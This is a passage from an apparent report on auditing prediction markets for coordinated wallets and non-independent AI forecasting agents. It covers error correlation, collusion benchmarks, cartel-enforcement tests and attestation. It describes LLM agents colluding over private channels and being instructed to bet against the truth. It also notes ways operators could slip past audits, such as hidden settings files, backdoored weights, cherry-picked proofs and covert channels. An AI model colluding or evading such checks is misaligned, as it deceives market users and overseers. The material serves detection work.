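The network method does much better on most groups, but it fails worst on monasa and TwoTrade. The central monasa wallet always kept some shares while it traded, so it didn't close its position in the way the method detects. Some TwoTrade wallets held their shares until the market resolved, which lowered the whole group's scores. Monasa could still be detected from other records, which showed that its 1,811 trading partners had all opened their accounts within 18 minutes of one another.

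The study built some groups by adding wallets that traded almost exclusively with existing members. The method searches for that same trait, so its high detection rates are less impressive than they look. The table also shows only how many suspicious trades the method catches, not how many honest ones it flags.

Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms aren't the main explanation. Even with a single cutoff of 0.8 for all markets, the method flagged almost nothing before June 2024. If it mostly caught honest dealers, it should have flagged many of their trades in that period. The method also doesn't use prices or the time between trades, yet 44% of high-scoring wallets that closed positions typically did so in under a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones.

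A more serious limitation for checking a consensus is that the method is designed to detect false volume. An operator who wants fifty wallets to look like fifty supporters can have them all buy from the public and hold their shares. These wallets don't trade with one another or close their positions, so they would get low scores. To find them, an analyst has to use funding, timing and account details.

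### Wallets that repeatedly buy together

Repeated joint buying is another clue. Kamat (2026), in *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun*, studied a site where users launch speculative crypto tokens. Kamat linked two wallets if they appeared together among the first ten purchases in at least three launches, then joined overlapping pairs into groups. If A is linked to B and B to C, all three are in one group even if A and C never bought the same token, so one false link can merge two unrelated groups.

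Kamat also asked whether the groups attracted other buyers. Suppose a launch with a five-wallet group has 20 buyers in its first half hour, while similar launches without a group have 10. Five of the 20 are the group's own wallets, so the increase in other buyers is 50%, not 100%. Kamat calls counting the group's own trades contamination, and removes those trades from launches both with and without groups. The same correction applies when an auditor checks whether a suspicious purchase in a prediction market drew in other traders.

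The group may not have caused even the corrected increase, since it may pick launches that would have been popular anyway. Kamat tried to account for this by comparing launches with similar characteristics, such as starting value and social-media links.

In October 2026 Kamat withdrew all the study's numerical results because the underlying records were faulty. Of 250 supposed purchases that were checked, 108 were sales, and in 20 launches the records contained only 23% of the real purchases. The grouping method and the correction for contamination are still sound ideas, but the study no longer provides evidence of how common such groups are or what effect they have. An analyst can catch this kind of error by comparing a random sample of records with the blockchain before looking for groups.

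*Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026), another study of the site, uses funding records as well as joint buying. It has no list of true owners either, so it compares its groups with a simpler baseline and keeps some of the data for a final test. These checks can show whether a pattern persists, but not who is behind it, a limit Kamat also acknowledges.

### Why most flagged wallets may be innocent

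Lawful market makers resemble coordinated wallets because they open and close positions quickly, and their programs often react to the same price at the same moment. Two of the largest traders in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election closed more than half of their positions within the same second. According to Sirolly and colleagues, they were profiting from price differences, not wash trading.

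Even a low rate of such mistakes matters when few wallets are actually under common control. Take 100,000 wallets of which 1%, or 1,000, belong to coordinated groups. Suppose a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 900 controlled wallets and 1,980 innocent ones, so the share of flagged wallets that are really controlled is

900 / (900 + 1,980) = 31%

Catching all 1,000 controlled wallets would raise the share of flagged wallets that are actually controlled to only 34%. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%. The share would also be higher if coordination were more common, reaching 88% with the original test if 14% of the wallets were controlled.

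A second test helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If the analyst retests the 2,880 flagged wallets with another method that has the same error rates, and the two tests err independently, about 95% of the wallets that fail both are controlled. But if half of the 1,980 innocent wallets belong to dealers or users of the same trading product whose wallets would fail both tests, the figure is only about 45%. Funding records therefore complement a timing test better than a second timing test would.

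These error rates are invented, and an analyst can't measure the real ones without a list of true owners. An analyst can partly solve this by testing the method on wallets whose ownership is known, such as the accounts that Prediction Arena disclosed. Even a confirmed list of one trader's accounts may be incomplete, though. Chainalysis linked more accounts to the French trader of 2024 than Polymarket had confirmed, so a method that flagged the extra accounts might at first have seemed wrong.

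### What an identity-checked venue can see

Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, while Sirolly and colleagues report that Polymarket did not as of November 2025. A venue that verifies identities can compare names, addresses and bank accounts, and check whether twenty accounts withdraw money to the same place. It can also ask customers for documents and an explanation. With a verified owner for each account, it could calculate Nechepurenko's H by customer without guessing which wallets belong together.

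Any venue, with or without identity checks, can also see which account placed each order. Polymarket's public feed shows changes in the order book but not who made them, and the blockchain records only completed trades, so only the venue can see when the same twenty accounts repeatedly place and cancel orders at the same moment. Login records may reveal a shared device or internet connection, although a family or an office can share these too.

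Identity checks don't settle whether one operator controls several accounts. Sirolly and colleagues note that wash trading, which US law prohibits, is hard to detect even on regulated exchanges, because account holders can make arrangements outside the exchange. A venue also can't normally see an operator's accounts on other venues.

The crypto exchanges where the public funding trail ends hold some of the missing information. An exchange that verifies its customers knows who withdrew the money that reached a Polymarket wallet. An outside analyst can't demand that record, but an authority may be able to. Kalshi has no public trail, but outsiders can ask it to publish H, calculated by verified customer, for its main markets. This would show how concentrated the trading was without naming anyone.

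## Testing whether agents judge independently

Wallet records may be evidence that twenty accounts share an owner, but they don't show how independent the accounts' forecasts are. Comparing the agents' mistakes is a better test. If the agents are usually wrong about the same questions, their agreement adds little information, whoever owns them. Finding out why they make the same mistakes takes other tests, most of which need the operator's cooperation.

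### Error correlation and the effective number of forecasters

Error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. For yes/no answers, count each answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If both agents are wrong on a share w of the questions, then

ρ = ( share that both get wrong − w² ) / ( w(1 − w) )

Suppose two agents each get 30% of the questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, would be 0. If both are wrong on 23.7%, ρ is 0.70, and when one agent is wrong, the other is also wrong 79% of the time.

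The effective number of forecasters follows from the variance of an average. If n forecasters each have error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) · [ 1 + (n − 1)ρ ]

For N independent forecasters the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives

N = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

With ten agents and ρ = 0.70, N is 10/7.3, or about 1.37. As more agents join, N approaches its ceiling of 1/ρ, or about 1.43. Going from ten agents to a thousand adds the equivalent of about 0.06 forecasters.

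When some pairs of agents are more correlated than others, ρ in the formula is the average correlation over all pairs. The formula does not account for any bias that the agents share, because correlation only measures how each agent's errors vary around that agent's average error.

### A market made up of copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, traded in the same LMSR market. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a quiz about common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Every agent started with $100 and saw the current price before trading. It bet only if its stated confidence in an answer exceeded that answer's price. Agents kept their winnings over 50 questions, so the accurate ones could bet more later.

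The honest agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. This difference is within the margin of error of about five points, so it doesn't show that the market was worse, but the other nine agents brought no visible benefit. In runs with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

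Because the agents saw the price, later ones could have copied earlier ones. That can't be the main explanation, since the correlation was also high when Begin and colleagues ran four models separately:

| Pairs compared | Error correlation | Effective number for ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with itself | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| GLM-4 9B with itself | 0.68 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with itself | 0.61 | 1.53 |
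| Llama 3.1 8B with itself | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Average, same model | 0.68 | 1.42 |
| Average, different models | 0.40 | 2.19 |

Using different models helps, but the 2.19 in the last row applies only if all ten agents run on different models. If five agents run on one model and five on another, 20 of the 45 pairs still share a model. The average correlation is then about 0.52 and the effective number about 1.75.

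Much of the correlation appears to come from a late stage of training. Developers usually train a model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers, teaching it to favour whichever one people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this preference training. In the Tulu 3 family, the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. It rose more for another model, from 0.18 to 0.64, but that model was barely better than guessing before preference training.

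The likely reason is that preference training makes a model's answers less varied. If a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B otherwise, two copies agree 52% of the time. If training raises the 60% to 95%, they agree about 90% of the time. The favoured answer may well be right, and the larger Tulu model's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%. So preference training can improve each agent while making extra copies less useful.

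Begin and colleagues also told some of the ten agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. The market was right 67.6% of the time with one such adversary and 59.6% with nine. When the agents debated instead of trading, accuracy was higher with one adversary (74.0%) and much lower with nine (44.0%).

In another set of runs, the adversaries skipped a bet whenever the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. With eight adversaries, this raised the market's accuracy from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues conclude that the rising cost of moving an LMSR price deters adversaries. But the researchers' program forced the adversaries to skip these bets, which made up 46% of their trades, so the result mostly shows that a market is more accurate when adversaries trade less. An operator who wants a false headline has no reason to skip those trades.

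The experiment differs from a real forecasting market in several ways. The models were small by current standards and answered from memory, and the questions already had known answers. TruthfulQA also targets misconceptions that models absorb from their training text, which probably raises the correlation. The agents stated 90% to 100% confidence regardless of how often they were right, so they bet heavily. Larger models aren't necessarily more independent, though. Begin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 350 language models in which errors were more correlated among more capable models.

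### Correlations on real questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared models from three companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each model gave one probability per question, based on the question's title and background. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the formula, three such models carry as much information as 1.18 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.30.

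Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, so Spiro removed the questions on which all three models were confidently right, about 27% of the total. The correlation hardly changed (0.78).

Earlier research that Spiro cites puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Comparing AI agents with that range may exaggerate the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so an outcome that nobody could have predicted pushes everyone's error in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and each reports a probability that differs from 50% by an independent random amount, typically 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, although they share no information or method. A fairer comparison would calculate the correlation for humans in the same way and on the same questions.

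The models also overestimated the chance of a Yes by 7 to 14 points on average. The correlation doesn't capture this shared bias.

Human forecasters who consult the same model could start to share its errors too. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected from their general movement towards the eventual outcome. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out that models influenced the forecasters.

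Correlated errors also matter when AI models decide the outcome on which a market pays out. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, asked three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, whether the events in 1,189 Kalshi questions had happened. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right 82.9% of the time. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

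Unanimous answers were often wrong as well. All three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on only about seven. One question asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models identified that their sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion, but they wrongly answered No because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The models had no contact with each other, so nobody arranged this mistake.

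In another version, Kota let the models read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, and Kota blames persuasive but mistaken arguments. But the revisions turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, and a net loss of two answers is far too small to explain a drop of almost seven points. The models' first answers were probably worse in this version, perhaps because the prompts were different.

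### Why correlation doesn't identify an operator

Copies of Llama reached a correlation of about 0.70 without sending each other messages, but deliberate copying can produce the same figure. Suppose ten agents run on unrelated models, are equally accurate and make independent errors. Each agent then replaces its own answer with a central program's answer on its own random share c of the questions. Two agents both submit the central answer on c² of the questions, so the correlation between their errors is c². If c is about 84%, the correlation is about 0.70.

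In both cases, ten forecasts carry about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, and the correlation doesn't show whether anyone arranged the consensus.

A low correlation doesn't rule out a common operator either. Begin and colleagues gave some agents the same instruction to bet against the truth, yet those agents' errors had a correlation of only 0.34, about half the figure for honest agents. In a contest with a single prize, an operator may even have its accounts submit opposite forecasts.

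### Comparison with known copies

An auditor can check whether suspicious agents give more similar answers than separate copies of one model normally do. The auditor runs perhaps twenty fresh copies of the model on the same questions, with no contact between them, and measures the correlation between each pair's answers. If the correlations are 0.60 to 0.70 for the fresh copies and 0.95 for the suspicious agents, the shared model probably isn't the whole explanation.

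This comparison is reliable only if the auditor knows how the agents are set up. A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy stayed about the same. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44. An auditor who tests at a higher temperature than the agents use could therefore mistake ordinary copies for a coordinated group. Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider requiring disclosure of the model behind each agent, but for this test the auditor would also need the temperature and the prompt.

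The comparison also takes many questions. If two agents have a measured correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.82 after 50 questions and 0.65 to 0.74 after 500. New accounts won't have that many resolved forecasts. An auditor could instead test the agents on older questions, but the agents may already have access to some of the answers.

Agents whose judgments correlate more than those of the auditor's own copies of a model may share a prompt or news feed as well as a model. They could still have different owners, like the users of the trading product that Barton and colleagues studied. The test also misses an operator who runs isolated copies of one model under separate accounts, because those copies correlate only as much as the auditor's own.

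### Giving agents different evidence

Kota gave all three models identical search results, so the study can't show how each would have responded to different evidence. An organiser can test this with a randomised experiment in a practice round. The organiser gives ten of twenty agents, chosen at random, a relevant document that the others can't find. All twenty submit sealed forecasts before and after the ten receive it.

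Suppose the ten agents with the document raise their forecasts by 20 points on average. If the other ten hardly move, there is no sign that the agents share information. If the others rise by 12 points, the document's contents have probably reached them through a side channel. If all twenty jump to the same figure, or none reacts, a central program may be setting the forecasts. The organiser can then give each agent a different document to find out which ones share information.

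Sealed forecasts are important because a public price also carries information. In Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, six language-model agents predicted the price of an asset for 50 periods without any way to communicate. Their predictions determined the price through the formula

price = ( average prediction for the next period + 3 ) / 1.05

If all six agents predict a price of 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value. If all six predict 100, the price is about 98, so the high prediction nearly comes true. Some of the 15 models tested produced speculative bubbles. Some advanced models valued the asset correctly when they traded with copies of themselves but began to follow trends when they traded with trend-followers. In a prediction market, the event decides the payout instead, but agents can still learn from each other's trades without a hidden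 channel.

To keep agents from finding the documents elsewhere, the organiser may have to invent the questions, and agents may treat invented questions differently from real ones. The test covers only the practice round, so it can't detect sharing that begins later. Isolated agents with the same prompt will also pass, even though whoever wrote the prompt influenced every forecast. Failing the test is evidence of shared information, but agents with different owners can share information too. The test's error rates are unknown, so an organiser should first try it on a group of agents that share notes and a group that don't.

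### Forcing one agent to deviate

Colluding agents with separate owners need some way to discourage cheating. Tran and Yu (2026) test for this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running simulated market, including the agents' histories and the random numbers that will affect their later choices. They force one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, then compare how its rival behaves in the two versions.

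For example, suppose two sellers both charge 1.81 and one is forced to cut its price by 10% to 1.63. If the rival also moves to 1.63 in the next period, its response is 1 per unit of the cut. A seller maximising only its current profit would respond by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response than that. They also check whether the forced cut loses money for the seller that made it, because otherwise the rival's response doesn't deter cheating.

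The test can tell apart agents whose prices look identical. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either a rival that copied its last price or a rival that often undercut it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. Agents trained against the price-copier ignored a 10% price cut, so undercutting them was profitable. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutter produced pairs that matched the cut in full, which made it lose money, and even in those pairs cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

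The agents' written reasoning was a poor predictor of their behavior. Untrained open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but didn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46% of its responses and matched rivals' price cuts, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices.

Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning programs in a trading market like the one Dou and colleagues studied. The programs traded cautiously but didn't punish a program that deviated, which fits Dou and colleagues' explanation that a flaw in learning can restrain trading. At low noise, where Dou and colleagues had found punishment, the other programs responded weakly and deviating was still profitable.

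A one-period deviation can miss agents that punish only large or repeated cheating. The test also requires a copy of the market, which an auditor can't make of a live exchange. Even in the laboratory, copies of some models don't behave identically. When Tran and Yu ran OpenAI's models twice without any deviation, the two runs gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, compared with 94% to 98% for models that Tran and Yu hosted on their own servers. This makes the results less precise.

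For an auditor looking for common control, the bigger limitation is that one operator's accounts have no need to punish each other, so a lack of punishment doesn't distinguish them from honest agents. A forced deviation might still expose a central plan. Suppose twenty accounts are each due to buy 2,500 shares, and the auditor stops one from buying. If the other nineteen buy more until the total reaches 50,000, a central program is probably tracking the total. Tran and Yu did not test for this.

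An auditor should also check that a test can detect coordination before trusting a negative result. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of a real incident, reports that every unexplained zero in its results came from a bug. Tran and Yu guard against such errors by testing agents they have told to punish.

### Comparing messages and actions with a benchmark

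An auditor who can read the agents' messages can compare what they write with what they do. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs, moving patients through hospital departments or scheduling meetings. All the agents used one public channel in the benchmark runs, and two of them also had a private channel in the test runs.

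The study measures actions by regret, which is how much more an agent could have scored by choosing differently if everyone else's choices had stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. For example, if each member of the pair could have gained 2 points and each of the others 6, the advantage is 4. If the advantage is larger than in the benchmark runs, the private channel may be helping the pair at the others' expense. Another language model reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

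The two measures often give different results. Some agents planned to collude and then acted normally, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. An auditor who read only the messages would wrongly accuse the first group and miss the second.

When nobody told the pair to collude, its advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, and the message rating rose by at least one point in two. The rise in 11 models is weak evidence that the private channel led to collusion, because random variation alone would produce a rise in about half the models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and the message rating rose by at least one point, also in 15.

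A tournament organiser could adapt this method by running the same agents with and without a shared channel and comparing their Brier scores. However, the auditor must already know which agents belong to the suspected group and have a benchmark for what the agents should have done. A tournament has that benchmark once its questions resolve, but traders on an exchange have no shared task, and honest traders also profit at each other's expense. Nakamura and colleagues mostly tested teams that ran on a single model. They note that a private channel gives the pair more room to communicate, so secrecy may not explain the whole effect.

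*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes looking for collusion in the models' internal activity. This might catch agents whose messages look innocent, but an auditor would need access to every model's inner workings, and an operator who rents a closed model can't provide that access.

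## Auditing published agent code: what it can and cannot establish

When an operator publishes its agents' code, an auditor can look directly for a shared prompt or data feed instead of inferring one from trades and errors. But the operator may be running different code, so the auditor first has to check that the published code is the code in use. Even if it is, much of what determines a forecast lies outside the code.

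### What the auditor needs to see

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an open contest in which agents forecast the outcomes of Polymarket questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov published a sample agent of about 500 lines, and one setting outside the code determines which language model it uses. They ran it with five models from different companies, using the same prompt, tools and schedule. Someone who compared only the code of those five agents would find no difference and couldn't tell which model produced which forecast.

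A full audit therefore needs:

- the source code, with the exact versions of the libraries it loads
- the prompts, including any text that the program inserts before each forecast
- the model and its exact version
- the data feeds, such as news searches and price histories
- the configuration, such as the temperature, the schedule and the addresses of other servers
- for each account, its owner and everyone who holds the key that signs its orders

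Anyone who holds an agent's signing key can act as the agent. Foresight Arena's contract checks the signature on each forecast, but it can't detect whether a program or a person chose the number. Evidence of who owns an agent has to come from registration records, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends an identity that links the operator to the software version and the wallet.

### Reproducible builds

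A compiler turns source code into the file a computer runs. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditor compiles the source and compares the resulting file's hash (a short fingerprint) with the hash of the operator's file. This takes little computing time, and the auditor has to trust only the compiler and the libraries. Ordinary builds often include details such as the time of compilation, so a mismatch may be harmless.

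If compiling the published code reproduces an agent's program file, the match shows that the file came from that code, but the operator may not be running that file. Smart contracts, which are programs that a blockchain executes, don't have this problem, because the blockchain publishes the compiled code it runs. An auditor can compile the source of Foresight Arena's scoring contract and compare the result with the code on the blockchain. The agents run on computers their operators control, so an auditor can't make the same comparison for them.

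Open-weight models allow a similar check. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a system in which anyone can recompute the fingerprint of a model's weights from the public download. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model.

### Remote attestation

Protected hardware can provide evidence of which program is running. The processor loads the program into an isolated area of memory and computes the program's hash. It signs the hash, together with a random number from the auditor, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one from the reproducible build. The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old signature.

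The signed attestation covers a program, so the auditor still has to connect that program to an account. One way is for the program to create the account's key pair inside the isolated memory and include the public key in the attestation. If a copy of the private key exists elsewhere, a different program could place the account's orders while the attested one runs unchanged.

Song (2026) writes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation moves trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and to the hardware's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing. The slowdown can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on newer chips with a careful configuration, and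 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so an independent measurement would be useful.

Attesting the agent doesn't verify a model that runs on somebody else's server. Foresight Arena's sample agent sends its requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models. An auditor could confirm that the agent requested a certain model, but not that this model answered. Song lists substitutions that a customer can't easily notice, such as a smaller model, a different hidden prompt or a cached answer to a similar request. If a provider gave ten agents the same cached answer, they would agree for a reason none of their operators knew about.

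### Proofs of what a model computed

A provider can also publish a fingerprint of the model's weights and then attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. The proof shows that a model with those weights produces that answer from the given prompt, and the auditor can check it without running the model. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip maker, but still relies on cryptographic assumptions and on the verification software having no serious bugs.

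Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 803 seconds per token. Newer systems prove a whole generated text at once instead of repeating the proof for every token, according to Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The table compares two systems from November 2026. The FlashProve figures are Anthropic's own, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the Sable figures are Solberg's.

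| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Time compared with ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
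| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The "times" figures aren't directly comparable, because Solberg used Sable's own inference engine as the baseline and Anthropic used vLLM, a widely used serving program.

An agent that forecasts only occasionally could afford these proofs. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. If ten agents each made four such requests in each of 50 rounds, the 2,000 proofs would cost $128 and take about 51 hours to generate on one GPU. They would fill 283 GB, and checking them on one processor core would take about 10.6 hours. Proving every request from a program that consults a model every few seconds would cost far more.

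Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of an integer version of the model, while ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic. In one test, Sable's integer version and the original model had the same most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. An operator therefore has to produce the forecasts with the integer version and can't count on proving an ordinary answer afterwards. FlashProve's 1,024-token limit leaves little room for news articles. FlashProve also requires deterministic output and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable is unsuitable for closed models because about 19,000 proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights.

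A valid proof also doesn't show how many times the operator ran the model. At a temperature above zero, an operator could generate twenty forecasts and submit the highest with a genuine proof. Sable derives its random choices partly from a number that the customer supplies. In a tournament, the organiser should supply that number, fix the prompt and require one forecast for each number issued. Solberg also suggests counting refusals, because a server could decline requests until it receives a number that produces the forecast the operator wants.

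Song proposes checking a random sample of the computation, which works with ordinary floating-point models. But at the default settings, the system may accept an answer in which just under half the tokens break the sampling rule. A forecast may be only two or three tokens at the end of a long answer, so this guarantee doesn't cover the forecast itself. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and doesn't close that gap. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces verification to about 12 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, but its guarantee depends on a "separability" assumption instead of the usual cryptographic ones.

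### Shared modules, endpoints and messages

Once the auditor knows which programs run, they should compare them. Many shared libraries are irrelevant, since thousands of unrelated programs use the same software to fetch web pages. It matters much more if agents share the part that chooses the probability, such as a prompt, a forecasting module or a table of starting estimates. Two modules can look different and do the same thing, so the auditor should also give each agent the same saved inputs and compare the results.

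The auditor then lists every network address that each agent can contact and checks the list against a log of its traffic. The sample agents in Foresight Arena share a model service, a web-search service and a relayer that submits their forecasts to the blockchain, all of which are ordinary parts of one product. An undocumented server that several agents contact just before they forecast needs an explanation. If an attested program can contact only the addresses listed in its code, the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's log to check the list.

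Agents can also pass messages through channels that look harmless. Foresight Arena's sample agent can post its full reasoning to a public archive. An auditor should check when each entry becomes readable, because other agents could copy a forecast they can read before the deadline.

The forecasts stay hidden until the deadline. Each agent submits a hash of its forecasts combined with a secret number, then reveals both, and the contract checks that they match the hash. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that this preserves independence because agents can't see their competitors' predictions. That is true of agents with different operators, but someone running ten agents can read all their forecasts before submitting any of the hashes.

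### What a clean audit leaves open

Agents read web pages, market descriptions and settings files before they forecast, and any of these can contain instructions. If somebody changes a starting estimate in a settings file from 0.50 to 0.70, the forecasts may move while the code stays the same. An auditor therefore needs a saved copy of everything the agent read. A Sable proof won't verify if the server adds a hidden instruction before the prompt, but it can't show who wrote the visible text or whether that text is true.

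An audit of the agents' code would miss behaviour stored in the model's weights, such as the correlated errors that Begin and colleagues traced to preference training. Someone could also train a model to favour one candidate and run it under unchanged public code. A fingerprint identifies the weights but doesn't show how the model will behave. Test questions may expose a general bias, but they can miss behaviour triggered by one rare phrase.

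Operators can also coordinate outside their programs. Two of them might agree by phone to use the same data feed, or one operator might switch off any agents that don't give the desired answer. Ten repositories under ten names may also belong to one person, who can easily have a language model write ten programs that look different.

### Ten agents with public code

Suppose ten agents, each with its own repository and registered owner, put the chance of an interest-rate cut between 68% and 72%. The organiser publishes 70% as the view of ten independent agents.

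All ten operators publish their source code and prompts. The auditor's build matches the operator's file for agents 1 to 8 but not for agents 9 and 10, and the auditor can't find out why. Agents 1 to 6 run in protected hardware that also holds the only copy of their signing keys, while agents 7 and 8 run on ordinary servers. Agents 1 to 4 use a closed model on a company's server, and agents 5 and 6 run an open-weight model inside the protected hardware.

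The auditor then notices that agents 1 to 4 download a settings file from the same address before every forecast. A saved copy gives a starting estimate of 0.70, a number that appears in none of the repositories.

| Claim | Agents for which the audit supports it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The published source produced the operator's file | 1 to 8 | The builds match |
| That program submitted the forecast | 1 to 6 | Attestation covers the program and its signing key |
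| The named model produced the forecast | 5 and 6 | Attestation covers the weights too |
| The agents used a common starting estimate | 1 to 4 | They read the same settings file |
| Nobody influenced the agent through its inputs | None | All ten read outside text before forecasting |
| The operators didn't coordinate privately | None | Their conversations aren't in the code |
| The agents have ten different owners | None | Repository names don't establish ownership |

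The organiser can no longer describe the ten forecasts as independent, because at least four of them started from the same number. The four agents may still have different owners, since the file could belong to a public service that four strangers use. The auditor should ask who maintains the file and compare its earlier versions with the agents' past forecasts. If the estimate in the file rose from 0.55 to 0.70 at noon, and the forecasts of agents 1 to 4 moved within the hour while those of agents 5 and 6 did not, the file probably caused the change.

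### Foresight Arena's record and the ERC-8004 registries

Foresight Arena's code is public, and its agents' predictions and scores are publicly recorded on the Polygon blockchain. Anyone can use these records to recalculate the scores or measure how correlated the agents' errors were. Each agent made about 350 resolved predictions over 50 rounds between January and April 2026, which is enough to measure the correlation fairly precisely unless many of the questions concerned the same event.

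A public record of forecasts doesn't show which program made them, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov don't describe any check that an agent runs the published code. The record can sometimes show that an agent isn't running that code. Their random agent should have an average Brier score of one-third. If it had scored 0.20, something other than the published program would almost certainly have been choosing the numbers. It scored 0.338, which is consistent with the published code but also with a person submitting random numbers.

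The record is also too short to identify skill. The best agent's Brier score was 0.0049 better than the market's, with a standard error of 0.0036, so luck could explain the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that limiting each agent to one submission per round provides Sybil resistance. But any blockchain address can register as an agent, so the limit doesn't restrict how many agents one operator enters.

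The contest's organiser also publishes summary scores under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. The standard has separate registries for identities, feedback and validation. Independent checkers could use the validation registry to record attestations and proofs of computation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on a main network. Auditors therefore had no ERC-8004 record of whether a registered agent ran in protected hardware or matched its published code.

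Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service. These figures don't cover Polygon, where Foresight Arena runs.

Scores in the feedback registry are easy to manipulate. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating v moves the average to any target τ when

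v = (n + 1)τ − nm

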